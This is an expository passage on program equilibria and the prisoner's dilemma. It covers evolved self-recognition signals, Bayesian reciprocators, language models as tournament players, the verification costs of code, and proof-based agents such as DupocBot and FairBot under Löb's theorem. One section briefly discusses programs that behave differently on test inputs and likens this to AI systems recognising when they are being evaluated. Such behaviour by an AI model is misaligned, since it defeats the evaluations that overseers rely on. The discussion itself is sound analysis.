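Signals of this kind can also arise without a designer. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) studied 164 strategies in a Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, the model copies one player, favouring those with high scores, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random, until only one strategy remains. The researchers trained three state machines to take over populations in which they started as half the players. Two of the three evolved an opening signal.

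One of them, TF1, opens by cooperating twice and then defecting, as a signal. If its opponent does the same, both cooperate from then on. Otherwise, TF1 hardly ever settles into cooperation. Against a copy of itself, TF1 loses only 2 points by signaling, because both defect in the third round and get 1 point each instead of 3. It can lose far more against other strategies. If an opponent responds to the defection by defecting for the rest of a 200-round match, TF1 can get at most 208 points, compared with 600 for steady cooperation.

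The signal's value therefore depends on how common the copies are. In a population of 14, thirteen TF1 players eliminated a single newcomer 99.7% of the time on average, compared with 92.9% if strategy had made no difference. Only one strategy resisted newcomers better, and it also used an opening signal, though one designed by a person. But TF1 ranked only 46th at taking over a population when it started as a single player. The best invader was a trained state machine that used no opening signal and did not defect first. It succeeded 21% of the time, about three times the rate expected by chance.

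These results support Binmore's argument that a strategy need only recognise its own copies, but only in populations where copies are common. A newcomer surrounded by other strategies does better by being nice to them. An opening signal is also a weaker test than CliqueBot's comparison of source code, because a different program can play the same moves. Two older strategies in the study open similarly to TF2, the other machine that evolved a signal, so TF2 cooperates with them.

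### Inferring motives

The Bayesian Reciprocator uses the whole of its opponent's behaviour as evidence, so it needs no fixed signal. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed it to infer what other players care about. With one other player, it maximises

*U* = *R*(self) + *b* × *R*(other),

where each *R* is a payoff and *b* is the probability it assigns to the other player's having the same goal as itself. When *b* is near 1, it values the other player's payoff as much as its own. When *b* is near 0, it behaves selfishly.

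Suppose two such players, Alice and Bob, take turns deciding whether to pay 1 point to give the other 3. Bob gives whenever 3*b* is more than 1, where *b* is the probability he assigns to Alice being like him, so *b* must be more than one third. He starts with *b* at one half and assigns one quarter each to her being selfish and her being unconditionally generous. If Alice refuses to give on her first turn, and accidents happen 2.5% of the time, Bayes' rule cuts *b* from 50% to about 2%. If she gives, *b* rises only to about 66%, because a generous player would also have given.

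Bob also considers what Alice has seen. If he refused her first, her refusal may be a fair response to someone who looked selfish, so he learns less about her motives from it. Tit for tat would respond to her refusal in the same way whether or not Bob had refused first.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in which the Bayesian Reciprocator competed with tit for tat, a more generous version of it, permanent defection and several other fixed rules. The Reciprocator became the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions they tried, and it sustained cooperation with more noise and smaller benefits from cooperating than the fixed rules could without it. Permanent defection still won when cooperation brought little benefit or when matches were very short, which left too little time to learn.

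This is strong evidence that recognising others helps, though the simulations made recognition easier than it would be among strangers. The Reciprocator began with a list of every type of player in the population and only had to work out which one it faced. It also had to be recognisable to succeed, because two Reciprocators cooperate fully only once each has inferred the other's goal from its moves. They could do this despite long rules and elaborate reasoning, as long as both were equipped to interpret what they saw.

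In *Inferring to C or not to C*, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) studied players that estimate how an opponent responds to cooperation and defection, then base their own behaviour on that estimate. Players that were slightly less generous than they believed their opponent to be could outperform a wider range of simple reactive strategies. When cooperation brought large benefits relative to its cost, being slightly more generous worked better.

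### Language models as players and authors

Researchers have recently entered language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in these tournaments. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested three early ones, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, against opponents that moved at random. It found that they cooperated more than people typically do, but that none was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once.

Whether a language model notices what its opponent is doing matters more for Axelrod's argument. Other work from 2024 found that models choosing one move at a time could fail to notice even that an opponent was copying their moves. Tit for tat is clear only to a player who can see that pattern, which those models apparently could not.

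Later language models look more capable. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used Axelrod's payoffs and found that the models won more and increased their lead over classic strategies as the number of rounds grew. Learning about opponents could explain this, but a fixed strategy that gained a little each round could also widen its lead.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven evolutionary tournaments with classic strategies, recording almost 32,000 decisions and the models' stated reasons for them. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. With Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to tit for tat at 10% and 25%, but not at 75%. An algorithm that used Bayesian inference performed well throughout, which again suggests that recognising other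 strategies helps.

In the newest study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the models know in advance that a game will last ten rounds, so the textbook strategy is to defect from the start. The study found that models from different companies and generations still differ in how much they cooperate, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

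Language models can also write a complete strategy before the match begins. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now superseded, for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. The models described each strategy in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python code. The cooperative and neutral strategies usually opened with cooperation and then played roughly like tit for tat. They did well in a tournament with 11 standard strategies written by people, while the aggressive ones did poorly.

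Tit for tat's fame probably helps explain this similarity. Even when Willis and colleagues disguised the game as a diplomatic or commercial problem, the models seemed to recognise its structure and drew on known strategies. Two such programs may work well together because their authors learned from the same literature, even if neither program could identify the other's rule from its moves.

The similarity helped less when moves were subject to error. With a 10% chance of error, the average score for pairs of cooperative strategies written by Claude fell from 2.99 points a round to 2.07 under the basic prompt, and the score for those written by ChatGPT-4o fell from 3.00 to 2.62. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can also hide mild aggression, because an opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

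Writing the strategy in advance also lets a user inspect and test the code before it plays, an advantage the researchers emphasise. They checked every generated program for safety by hand, repaired bugs where the intention was clear, and replaced the programs they could not repair. Opponents in the tournament could not inspect the code, so they still had to learn from the moves.

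## What makes a program easy to check: being short, analysable or standard?

An opponent that can read a program's code still has to work out what the program will do. The effort this takes, called the verification cost, depends on both the program and the property being checked. For example, an opponent may be able to check easily that a program will cooperate with it today, but have no way to check that the program would cooperate with everyone.

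Being short does the least to make a program easy to check. Familiar code is the easiest to check, but only for authors who have agreed on it in advance. Authors without such an agreement have to rely on code they can analyse.

### Short code

Tit for tat had four statements and was easy to predict, but a short program can also be very hard to predict. The program below ignores its opponent and looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers.

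```
for each even number n from 4 to 10^100:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        return defect
return cooperate
```

A reader can understand all four lines in a few seconds. But without a proof of the conjecture or a counterexample, the reader can predict the program's action only by carrying out the search, which covers too many numbers for any computer to check. A proof would make the same code easy to predict, so how hard a program is to verify also depends on what the reader knows.

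Nobody would submit this program, because it would never finish in time to play, but a usable program can raise the same difficulty. For example, a program could treat the opponent's file as one long number, double it, and defect only if the result is not the sum of two primes. A computer can usually find two suitable primes fairly quickly, so an opponent can run the program on its own file to see whether it cooperates. But running the program can never show that it cooperates with everybody, because there are infinitely many numbers to check.

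For some agents, even unlimited time to search for proofs would not be enough to establish what they will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, represent agents as formulas of arithmetic and reason about them in a tower of proof systems. The lowest is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and each higher system adds the assumption that the one below it is consistent. They point out that it is easy to write agents for which no system in the tower can prove whether they cooperate. One example is an agent that cooperates if and only if all the systems in the tower, taken together, are consistent.

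A long program, by contrast, can be easy to predict. A million-line program whose last line is "return cooperate" cooperates with everyone if no earlier line returns an action and the program always reaches its end, whatever the other lines calculate. A computer can search a million lines for another return statement in about a second. Showing that the program always reaches its end may be harder. This is easy if every loop runs a fixed number of times, but if one loop runs until it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the reader has the same problem as with the four-line program.

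### Analysable code

No general test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it cooperates. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers every property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the property holds.

No test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it cooperates with CliqueBot. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then cooperates if M finishes. The new program cooperates with CliqueBot exactly if M finishes, so a perfect test for cooperation would also determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

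Program games normally admit only programs that halt. An opponent can then, at least in principle, run a program to learn how it will be treated, but there is still no general test for properties that concern every possible opponent, such as cooperating with all of them. Suppose a program runs M again, for as many steps as the opponent's file has characters, then defects if M has finished and cooperates otherwise. This program always halts, and it cooperates with everyone exactly if M never finishes, so no general test can determine whether such a program cooperates with everyone.

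Similarly, some computable strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma have no computable best reply, according to *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*. An opponent could have the complete code of such a strategy and still be unable to play optimally against it. But if the strategy is a finite state machine, an algorithm can always find a best reply.

Rice's theorem concerns tests that must work for all programs, so a checker can still answer correctly for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. Players in a program game have good reason to write programs that such a checker can verify, because an opponent that cannot verify cooperation may defect. They can use bounded loops, avoid hidden inputs and keep the number of branches small.

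If a program's loops are bounded, a reader can calculate the longest it could run. Tennenholtz's own language has no loops, and he requires programs in other languages to reach a final action whatever programs the other players submit.

A hidden input is anything that affects a program's action but does not appear in its code, such as the time of day, a random number or a record of earlier games. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, treats any stored data that a program uses as part of the program. Under this rule, a program that adds a result to its records becomes a different program, so a reader has to check the new version.

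Each branch in a program can double the number of cases to check. Ten independent yes-or-no tests produce up to 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. The lookup table that won Harper and colleagues' tournament has 64 entries. A reader with the code could check all 64 quickly, while an opponent that saw only the table's moves would need many rounds to work out the rule and might never see some entries used.

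In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) check whether a program ever reads the part of memory that holds its private random numbers. This is a practical substitute for testing whether the program's action depends on those numbers, which Rice's theorem rules out in general. If the program does read that memory, the checker records a special symbol in place of the program's action, and other programs can punish it.

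This check is stricter than it needs to be, because it rejects a program that reads a random number but never uses it. An author who knows about the check can avoid this by not reading the number. Strict checks like this are reasonable when authors can write programs to pass them, but they work poorly when the programs already exist and nobody wants to rewrite them.

### Standard code

A reader who already knows a program can recognise it without analysing it. CliqueBot does this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard learned of only as his own paper was going to press.

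Howard credited Ken Binmore with the idea of players who have their Gödel numbers, which encode their programs as numbers, written on their foreheads. Howard imagined a tournament of masked players who could not recognise one another as individuals but could read one another's code. His self-recognising program, written in BASIC, has 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program compares the opponent's first 18 lines with its data, then compares the next 18 with the same data, with the word DATA added before each line. If every line matches, the opponent is a copy.

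In Howard's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 2 points and mutual defection 1. He considered a tournament of five self-recognising programs and five that always defect. Each self-recogniser cooperates with its four copies and defects against the five defectors, scoring 13 points. Each defector scores 9. Howard noted that James Graaskamp's entry in Axelrod's tournament had also tried to recognise its twin, but had to rely on the first 56 moves.

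Cooper and colleagues place a 1998 treatment by the economist Ariel Rubinstein between Howard's paper and Tennenholtz's 2004 paper in the history of program games. Tennenholtz turned text comparison into a general method for any number of players. All players submit the same program, which lists what each player should do and how to punish each player. Each copy uses its player's number to find its part, so identical programs can produce different actions. If one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs carry out the punishment listed for that player.

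Exact matching fails if two programs differ even slightly. Howard's program stores each line of the opponent's code under the name yourline$. Suppose ten authors want to submit his program, and five of them change this name to theirline$ throughout, including in the data. Each version recognises its own copies but defects against the other version, because the texts don't match. Every program then scores 13 points, the same as if the five programs of the other version always defected. If all ten were identical, each would score 18.

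Howard saw this problem. He wrote that a few extra spaces would be enough to divide the population into types that cooperate only among themselves, and remarked that such divisions also exist in the real world. In an interview with Filan (2026) for *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Oesterheld gave another example. One author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Their programs defect against each other even though both authors had the same idea.

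The inventors' own programs could not have recognised each other as copies. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his in BASIC, whereas McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, the mathematical study of what computers can calculate.

### Looser matching and prior agreement

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses to play the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed in every other respect. But each program must first establish which subroutine its opponent will actually use. In general, that is a question about behaviour, so no test works for every program. The idea works best with a convention that fixes where the subroutine goes and prevents other code from overriding it.

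Another option is to give each program a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues object that this still requires programmers to anticipate one another, because every program on the list must cooperate in return. The lists would also be awkward to update, because adding a newcomer to one program's list changes that program's text, which then no longer matches its entry in the other programs' lists.

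Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that cooperate only with opponents they recognise as kin. He proved that these programs are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers with a different program cannot displace them. Programs that sacrifice themselves for such kin are not stable. As with CliqueBot, though, stability protects a group that has already formed but does not help two groups with different definitions of kin cooperate.

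An advantage of standard code is that most of the verification can be done in advance. Somebody has to show once that two CliqueBots cooperate and that no opponent can exploit them. After that, a reader only has to compare two files. The standard can be as long and intricate as needed, because readers can recognise it without understanding it.

But the players must first agree on which standard to use. That is easy if they can talk beforehand, as Oesterheld told Filan, because one can show the other a program and ask them to use it too. It is much harder for people who write their programs independently and at different times, especially if the programs do more than play the prisoner's dilemma. The players also need a common programming language, which Tennenholtz assumes they have.

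The players may also prefer different standards. One standard program might give each player 3 points, and another might give them 1.5 and 4, which the second player would prefer. If each submits the program they prefer, the texts differ and both get 1 point. Either standard is an equilibrium once both players have adopted it, so reading each other's code solves the problem of trust, but they still have to bargain over which standard to use.

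### Text, simulation and proof

Two other methods don't require identical code. A program can run its opponent to see what it does, or it can try to prove something about the opponent's behaviour.

Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends.

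This chain has an average length of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is 99 when ε is 0.01 and 2 when ε is one third. A larger ε saves computation but makes the program easier to exploit. A permanent defector gets 5 points with probability ε and otherwise 1, for an average of 1 + 4ε. An opponent that defects only occasionally can do slightly better. With Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply only if ε is at most one third. This is the same threshold as for tit for tat, with 1 − ε in place of *w*, because each simulation works like an earlier round.

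Simulation becomes harder with more players. Cooper and colleagues point out that in a three-player game each simulation would start an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the process may never finish. They solve this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers to control how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without such a source, simulation-based programs, though more robust than Tennenholtz's text comparison, cannot support all the same bargains in some games.

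A proof can cover many situations at once, whereas a simulation covers only the one it runs. LaVictoire and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. It is a version of DupocBot with no limit on proof length. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. *loebian cooperation version 2* describes a program that uses a proof checker to recognise similar implementations of its own algorithm, whatever their coding style or comments. Programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with Oesterheld's simulator.

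Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of computation. For simplicity, Critch and colleagues have their programs try every string of characters up to a fixed length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 characters. Practical provers search far more efficiently, and a program could supply the proof itself, so that its readers don't have to search for one. Proofs may still be out of reach for some code, such as Cooper and colleagues' example of a large neural network. It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the network's output, but a simulator can run the network.

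The table compares the three methods.

| Method | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare the texts** | One pass through both files | Any difference in wording, however harmless |
| **Run the program** | The opponent's running time, plus any nested simulations | Endless mutual simulation, or behaviour that appears only in other situations |
| **Prove a property** | A search that can grow exponentially with the length of the proof | Opaque code, or a true statement with no proof short enough to find |

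Simulation and proof are more tolerant of differences in wording than text comparison is, because they depend mainly on what the opponent does. This doesn't help CliqueBot, though. Filan noted that the two wordings of CliqueBot also behave differently, since each cooperates only with its own text. A simulator that runs either version will find that it defects, and will usually defect in return. So an author who submits CliqueBot gives up cooperation with tolerant programs as well as with other cliques.

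### Changes that the other player cannot see

All three methods assume that a reader has the opponent's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information. In their model, each program produces a signal, and the other player's program acts on that signal instead of on the code. Transparency ranges from full, where every program has its own signal, to none, where all programs produce the same one.

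Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes. That is, for any program *π* the player might submit, any signal *μ* it might receive and any action *x*, there must be a program *ρ* that produces the same signal as *π* and plays *x* when it receives *μ*. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomises, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

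Suppose two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The first player could switch to a program that gives the second program the same signal but defects. The second program would still cooperate, so the first player would get 5 points instead of 3, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium. Similarly, in any game, a player whose action is not a best reply to the other's can switch to a better one unnoticed, so in equilibrium both actions must be best replies. Conversely, any pair of actions that are best replies to each other remains an equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that always play them.

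In the prisoner's dilemma, players can't cooperate in equilibrium if even one of them can deviate undetected. That player must defect, since defection is always the best reply. The other player would get 0 points by cooperating and can secure at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too. A player therefore gains nothing by publishing its own code if the opponent's code remains unreadable.

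The amount of information matters less than what it is about. If readers can see 99.9% of a program's code but the one hidden line can override the result of all the others, the theorem still applies. On the other hand, a single bit can be enough for cooperation if it reveals whether the opponent is CliqueBot. No other program produces that signal, so the opponent can detect when a player switches to one.

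Tests have the same weakness as partly hidden code. Duclaux and colleagues consider an observer that sees only how a program responds to a fixed set of test inputs. The player can then change how the program responds to any other input without being detected. Testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish inputs in the real interaction from test inputs. Duclaux and colleagues compare this problem to the concern that AI systems may recognise when they are being evaluated.

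Howard drew a similar contrast with an idea from biology. A gene might give its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also make them generous to anyone else who has the label. Mutants that have the beard but aren't generous can exploit this arrangement. Howard argued that in his tournament a program's code is both the gene and the label, so no program can display the label without behaving accordingly.

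That argument depends on the published file being the one that chooses the action. Tennenholtz ensures this by having a shared computer run the submitted files and by assuming that players carry out the actions their programs select. Without such an arrangement, a company could publish CliqueBot and run a different program on its own servers. An opponent could then compare the published file with its own, simulate it or prove theorems about it without learning what the company would do.

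## What can agents afford to prove about each other?

An agent that can prove how its opponent will act doesn't need matching code or a prior agreement. What it can prove depends on how long a proof it can search for and on how the opponent reaches its decision. There may be a short proof that the opponent cooperates if it does so because its own search succeeded, but if it cooperates because that search found nothing, the shortest proof may be too long to use, even when the program is tiny and a human reader can see what it will do.

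### How DupocBot decides

DupocBot's name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch and colleagues wrote it in Python. In plain words, the program is:

```
DupocBot(k), given the opponent's source code:
    search all proofs of at most k characters for one that shows
        "the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)"
    if the search finds one:
        return cooperate
    return defect
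```

The number *k* is the proof budget, the maximum length of the proofs the program searches for. The program's author chooses *k* and writes it into the code. The statement in quotation marks is about what the opponent does when it reads DupocBot's code, so DupocBot needs a copy of its own code, which it can reconstruct by quining. The search passes each string of up to *k* characters to a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs of the quoted statement.

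The proofs are written in a fixed formal system, S, which contains Peano arithmetic. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, S can express claims about what a program does and which proofs exist.

With a budget of ten characters, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short. A larger budget solves this. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a single general proof shows that CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(*k*) for every budget *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* mainly means writing out that number, which takes about log *k* characters, or 30 binary digits for a budget of a billion. As *k* grows, it soon exceeds the length of the proof.

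No opponent can exploit DupocBot if S is sound, meaning that S proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof in S that its opponent cooperates, so the opponent must cooperate too. DupocBot defects against DefectBot no matter how many characters its proof budget allows, because a sound S cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. It cooperates with CooperateBot only when its budget is above some threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues did not calculate.

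### Two copies of DupocBot

When DupocBot meets its own copy, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof of cooperation would seem to have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

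The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose S can prove the conditional statement "if S proves *P*, then *P* is true". Löb showed that S can then prove *P* itself. In symbols, ⊢ *P* means that S proves *P*, and □*P* is the statement, written in the language of S, that a proof of *P* exists:

if ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

A consistent S can't prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*, even though this would only express confidence in its own proofs. Let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □*P* → *P* is equivalent to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that S is consistent. If S could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

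Let *P* be the statement "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its copy". If *P* has a proof within the length limit, the search will find it and the program will cooperate, so *P* will be true. This conditional statement can be proved in S from the program's code. If we ignore the length limit, Löb's theorem then gives a proof of *P*.

Löb's argument avoids the endless regress by using a sentence about its own provability. Logicians know how to construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then *P*". The argument then has four steps, all of which S can carry out:

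1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. S can check that proof, and so prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof of *P*.
2. By assumption, if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true. So if Ψ has a proof, *P* is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is equivalent to Ψ, so S has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, *P* follows from step 2.

The same argument doesn't show that the copies defect, because it would need the premise "if S proves that they defect, then they defect". The copies defect only if there is no proof within the budget that they cooperate. To infer this from a proof that they defect, S would have to prove that it never proves both, and so that it is free of contradictions up to a certain proof length. Barasz and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the programs cooperate when they find a proof.

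CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against one that cooperates. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other will, so Löb's theorem now leads to mutual defection.

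### Löb's theorem with a limited budget

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but DupocBot stops searching at *k* characters. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for limited proofs, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let □ₖ mean that a proof of at most *k* characters exists. In the form that DupocBot needs, the theorem is:

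if ⊢ (for all *k* > *k*₁, □ₖ *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*)), then ⊢ (for all *k* > *k*₂, *p*(*k*)).

*k*₁ can be any threshold, and the theorem guarantees that a suitable *k*₂ exists without giving its value. Each side requires a single proof that covers all values of *k*.

The theorem also requires S to be able to describe any computable function, write the number *k* in about log *k* characters, and use abbreviations. S must also be able to check its own proofs without using too much space. Confirming that a given proof of *n* characters is valid takes a proof in S of at most E(*n*) characters, and Critch expects E(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in practical systems.

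More generally, the premise can refer to proofs of up to *f*(*k*) characters, provided that *f* is computable and grows faster than E applied to any multiple of log *k*. If E is proportional to *n*, then *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*. DupocBot searches proofs of up to *k* characters, and *k* grows far faster than log *k*. As in the match with CooperateBot, the logarithm appears because most of the proof is the same for every budget and only the number changes.

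Duclaux and colleagues specified S completely and proved a bound on the work needed to check a proof, instead of assuming one. For a proof of length *n*, their bound grows like *n*¹⁶. That is slow enough for the argument, which only requires checking proofs whose length grows about as slowly as a power of log *k*. But the resulting guarantee may apply only when *k* is very large. Ignoring constant factors, (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ stays below *k* only once *k* exceeds about 3 × 10³². Two DupocBots might cooperate with far smaller budgets, but this bound doesn't show that they do.

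Critch proved that two programs that aren't copies of each other will still cooperate if each one always cooperates after finding a proof that the other does. Their proof-search budgets must be large enough and include an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues also described a version that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least probability *q*. If two such programs have *q* set to 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

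### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues had studied the same questions with FairBot, whose proofs can be any length. Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft from 2012, that two FairBots cooperate. Allowing proofs of any length makes the logic much simpler, but nobody could build the agents. LaVictoire and colleagues call them "computationally intractable" and imagine them consulting an oracle that identifies which statements have proofs.

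FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 points, although it could safely defect and get 5. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only with opponents that pass two tests. Peano arithmetic must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a stronger system, PA+1, must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

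The second test needs the stronger system because it has to establish that a proof doesn't exist. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that there is no such proof. Peano arithmetic can prove that DefectBot defects, but if it were inconsistent, it would also prove that DefectBot cooperates. Ruling that out requires the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PA+1 includes this consistency as an extra axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with FairBot or with copies of itself.

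### A cooperator that may be too hard to verify

This problem changes when agents have limited computation. For any particular *n*, S can prove that it contains no proof of a contradiction up to *n* characters long, because there are only finitely many strings to check. But that proof may be too long for the reader to verify.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot:

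```
CupodTrollBot(k), given the opponent's source code:
    search all proofs of at most k characters for one that shows
        "the opponent is CupodBot(k)"
    if the search finds one:
        return defect
    return cooperate
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot faces DupocBot with the same budget. The quoted statement is false and S is sound, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates for any *k*. A person can work this out in a few seconds, but DupocBot needs a proof in S, at most *k* characters long, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters found nothing.

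S can quickly prove that DupocBot is not CupodBot by comparing the two files. But S must also rule out that it proves the opposite. The person's reasoning relied on S being sound, which S can't assume about itself. If a short enough proof exists, DupocBot finds it, and it and CupodTrollBot both cooperate and get 3 points each. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 5 points and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

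Duclaux and colleagues could not determine which of these happens. They proved that if DupocBot's search succeeds, then S can prove in about *k* characters that no proof in S of up to about *k* characters reaches a contradiction. As far as they know, whether S can do this is an open problem.

Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, traces this problem to Harvey Friedman, who proved in 1979 that a system's proof of its own consistency up to length *n* must have at least *n*^ε characters, for some ε above zero. For some proof systems, logicians have raised this minimum to about *n*/(log *n*)², which grows almost as fast as *n*. Pudlák also showed that, for a large class of systems, a proof exists whose length is at most some fixed power of *n*. This is far shorter than checking every possible proof, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with *n*, as Freund and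 Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*.

These bounds don't determine the outcome when DupocBot and CupodTrollBot have equal budgets, but they do imply that DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates if its budget is sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's. If the shortest proofs grew like *n*², for example, DupocBot would need a budget of around a trillion characters to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails with a budget of a million.

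The required proof length probably grows much faster if the program being read uses a sufficiently stronger proof system than its reader. Pudlák conjectures that no fixed power of *n* bounds this length. He also explains that this must be extremely difficult to prove because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of computer science.

### Some failures have no certificate within the budget

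One might hope that whenever a search with budget *k* fails, S has a proof of at most *k* characters that it failed. Duclaux and colleagues show that this can't be true in general, using a program that does the opposite of what S proves about it:

```
AntiBot(k), given the opponent's source code:
    search all proofs of at most k characters for one that shows
        "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)"
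    if the search finds one:
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, no proof of the quoted statement fits within the budget. If one did, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement false, and S is sound, so it cannot prove a false statement. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.

The quoted statement is therefore true. If every failed search had a certificate within its own budget, S would have a proof of at most *k* characters that AntiBot defects against itself, which the previous paragraph ruled out. So for at least some programs, a certificate of failure must be longer than any proof the program searched. The argument doesn't show how much longer.

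### DupocBot against CupodBot

AntiBot is a contrived example, but the same thing happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. They thought symmetry might prove it, since the programs are mirror images and so should take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. However, swapping the two actions in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof checker, so a proof that one program cooperates might be shorter than the matching proof that its mirror image defects.

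Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in November 2026 by making S itself symmetrical. Their system has one symbol for each action and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of exactly the same length. The outcome follows in three steps:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, while CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the symbols turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
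2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and a sound system can't prove something false.
3. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This is true for every *k*. It also means that S has no proof of at most *k* characters that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, although CupodBot always does. The result depends on S treating the two actions symmetrically, and a system that didn't would need a separate proof.

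The next table compares four programs that all cooperate with DupocBot when both sides have the same large budget.

| Program | Why it cooperates with DupocBot | DupocBot's action | Program's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | It has no other action | Cooperates | 3 |
| **DupocBot** | Its search finds a proof | Cooperates | 3 |
| **CupodTrollBot** | Its search fails | Unknown | 3 or 0 |
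| **CupodBot** | Its search fails | Defects | 0 |

### Proving outcomes instead of running the programs

Nobody has established these outcomes by running the code as written, because trying every string up to the budget would take far too long. But Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would cooperate within a fraction of a second if the search tried the right proof first.

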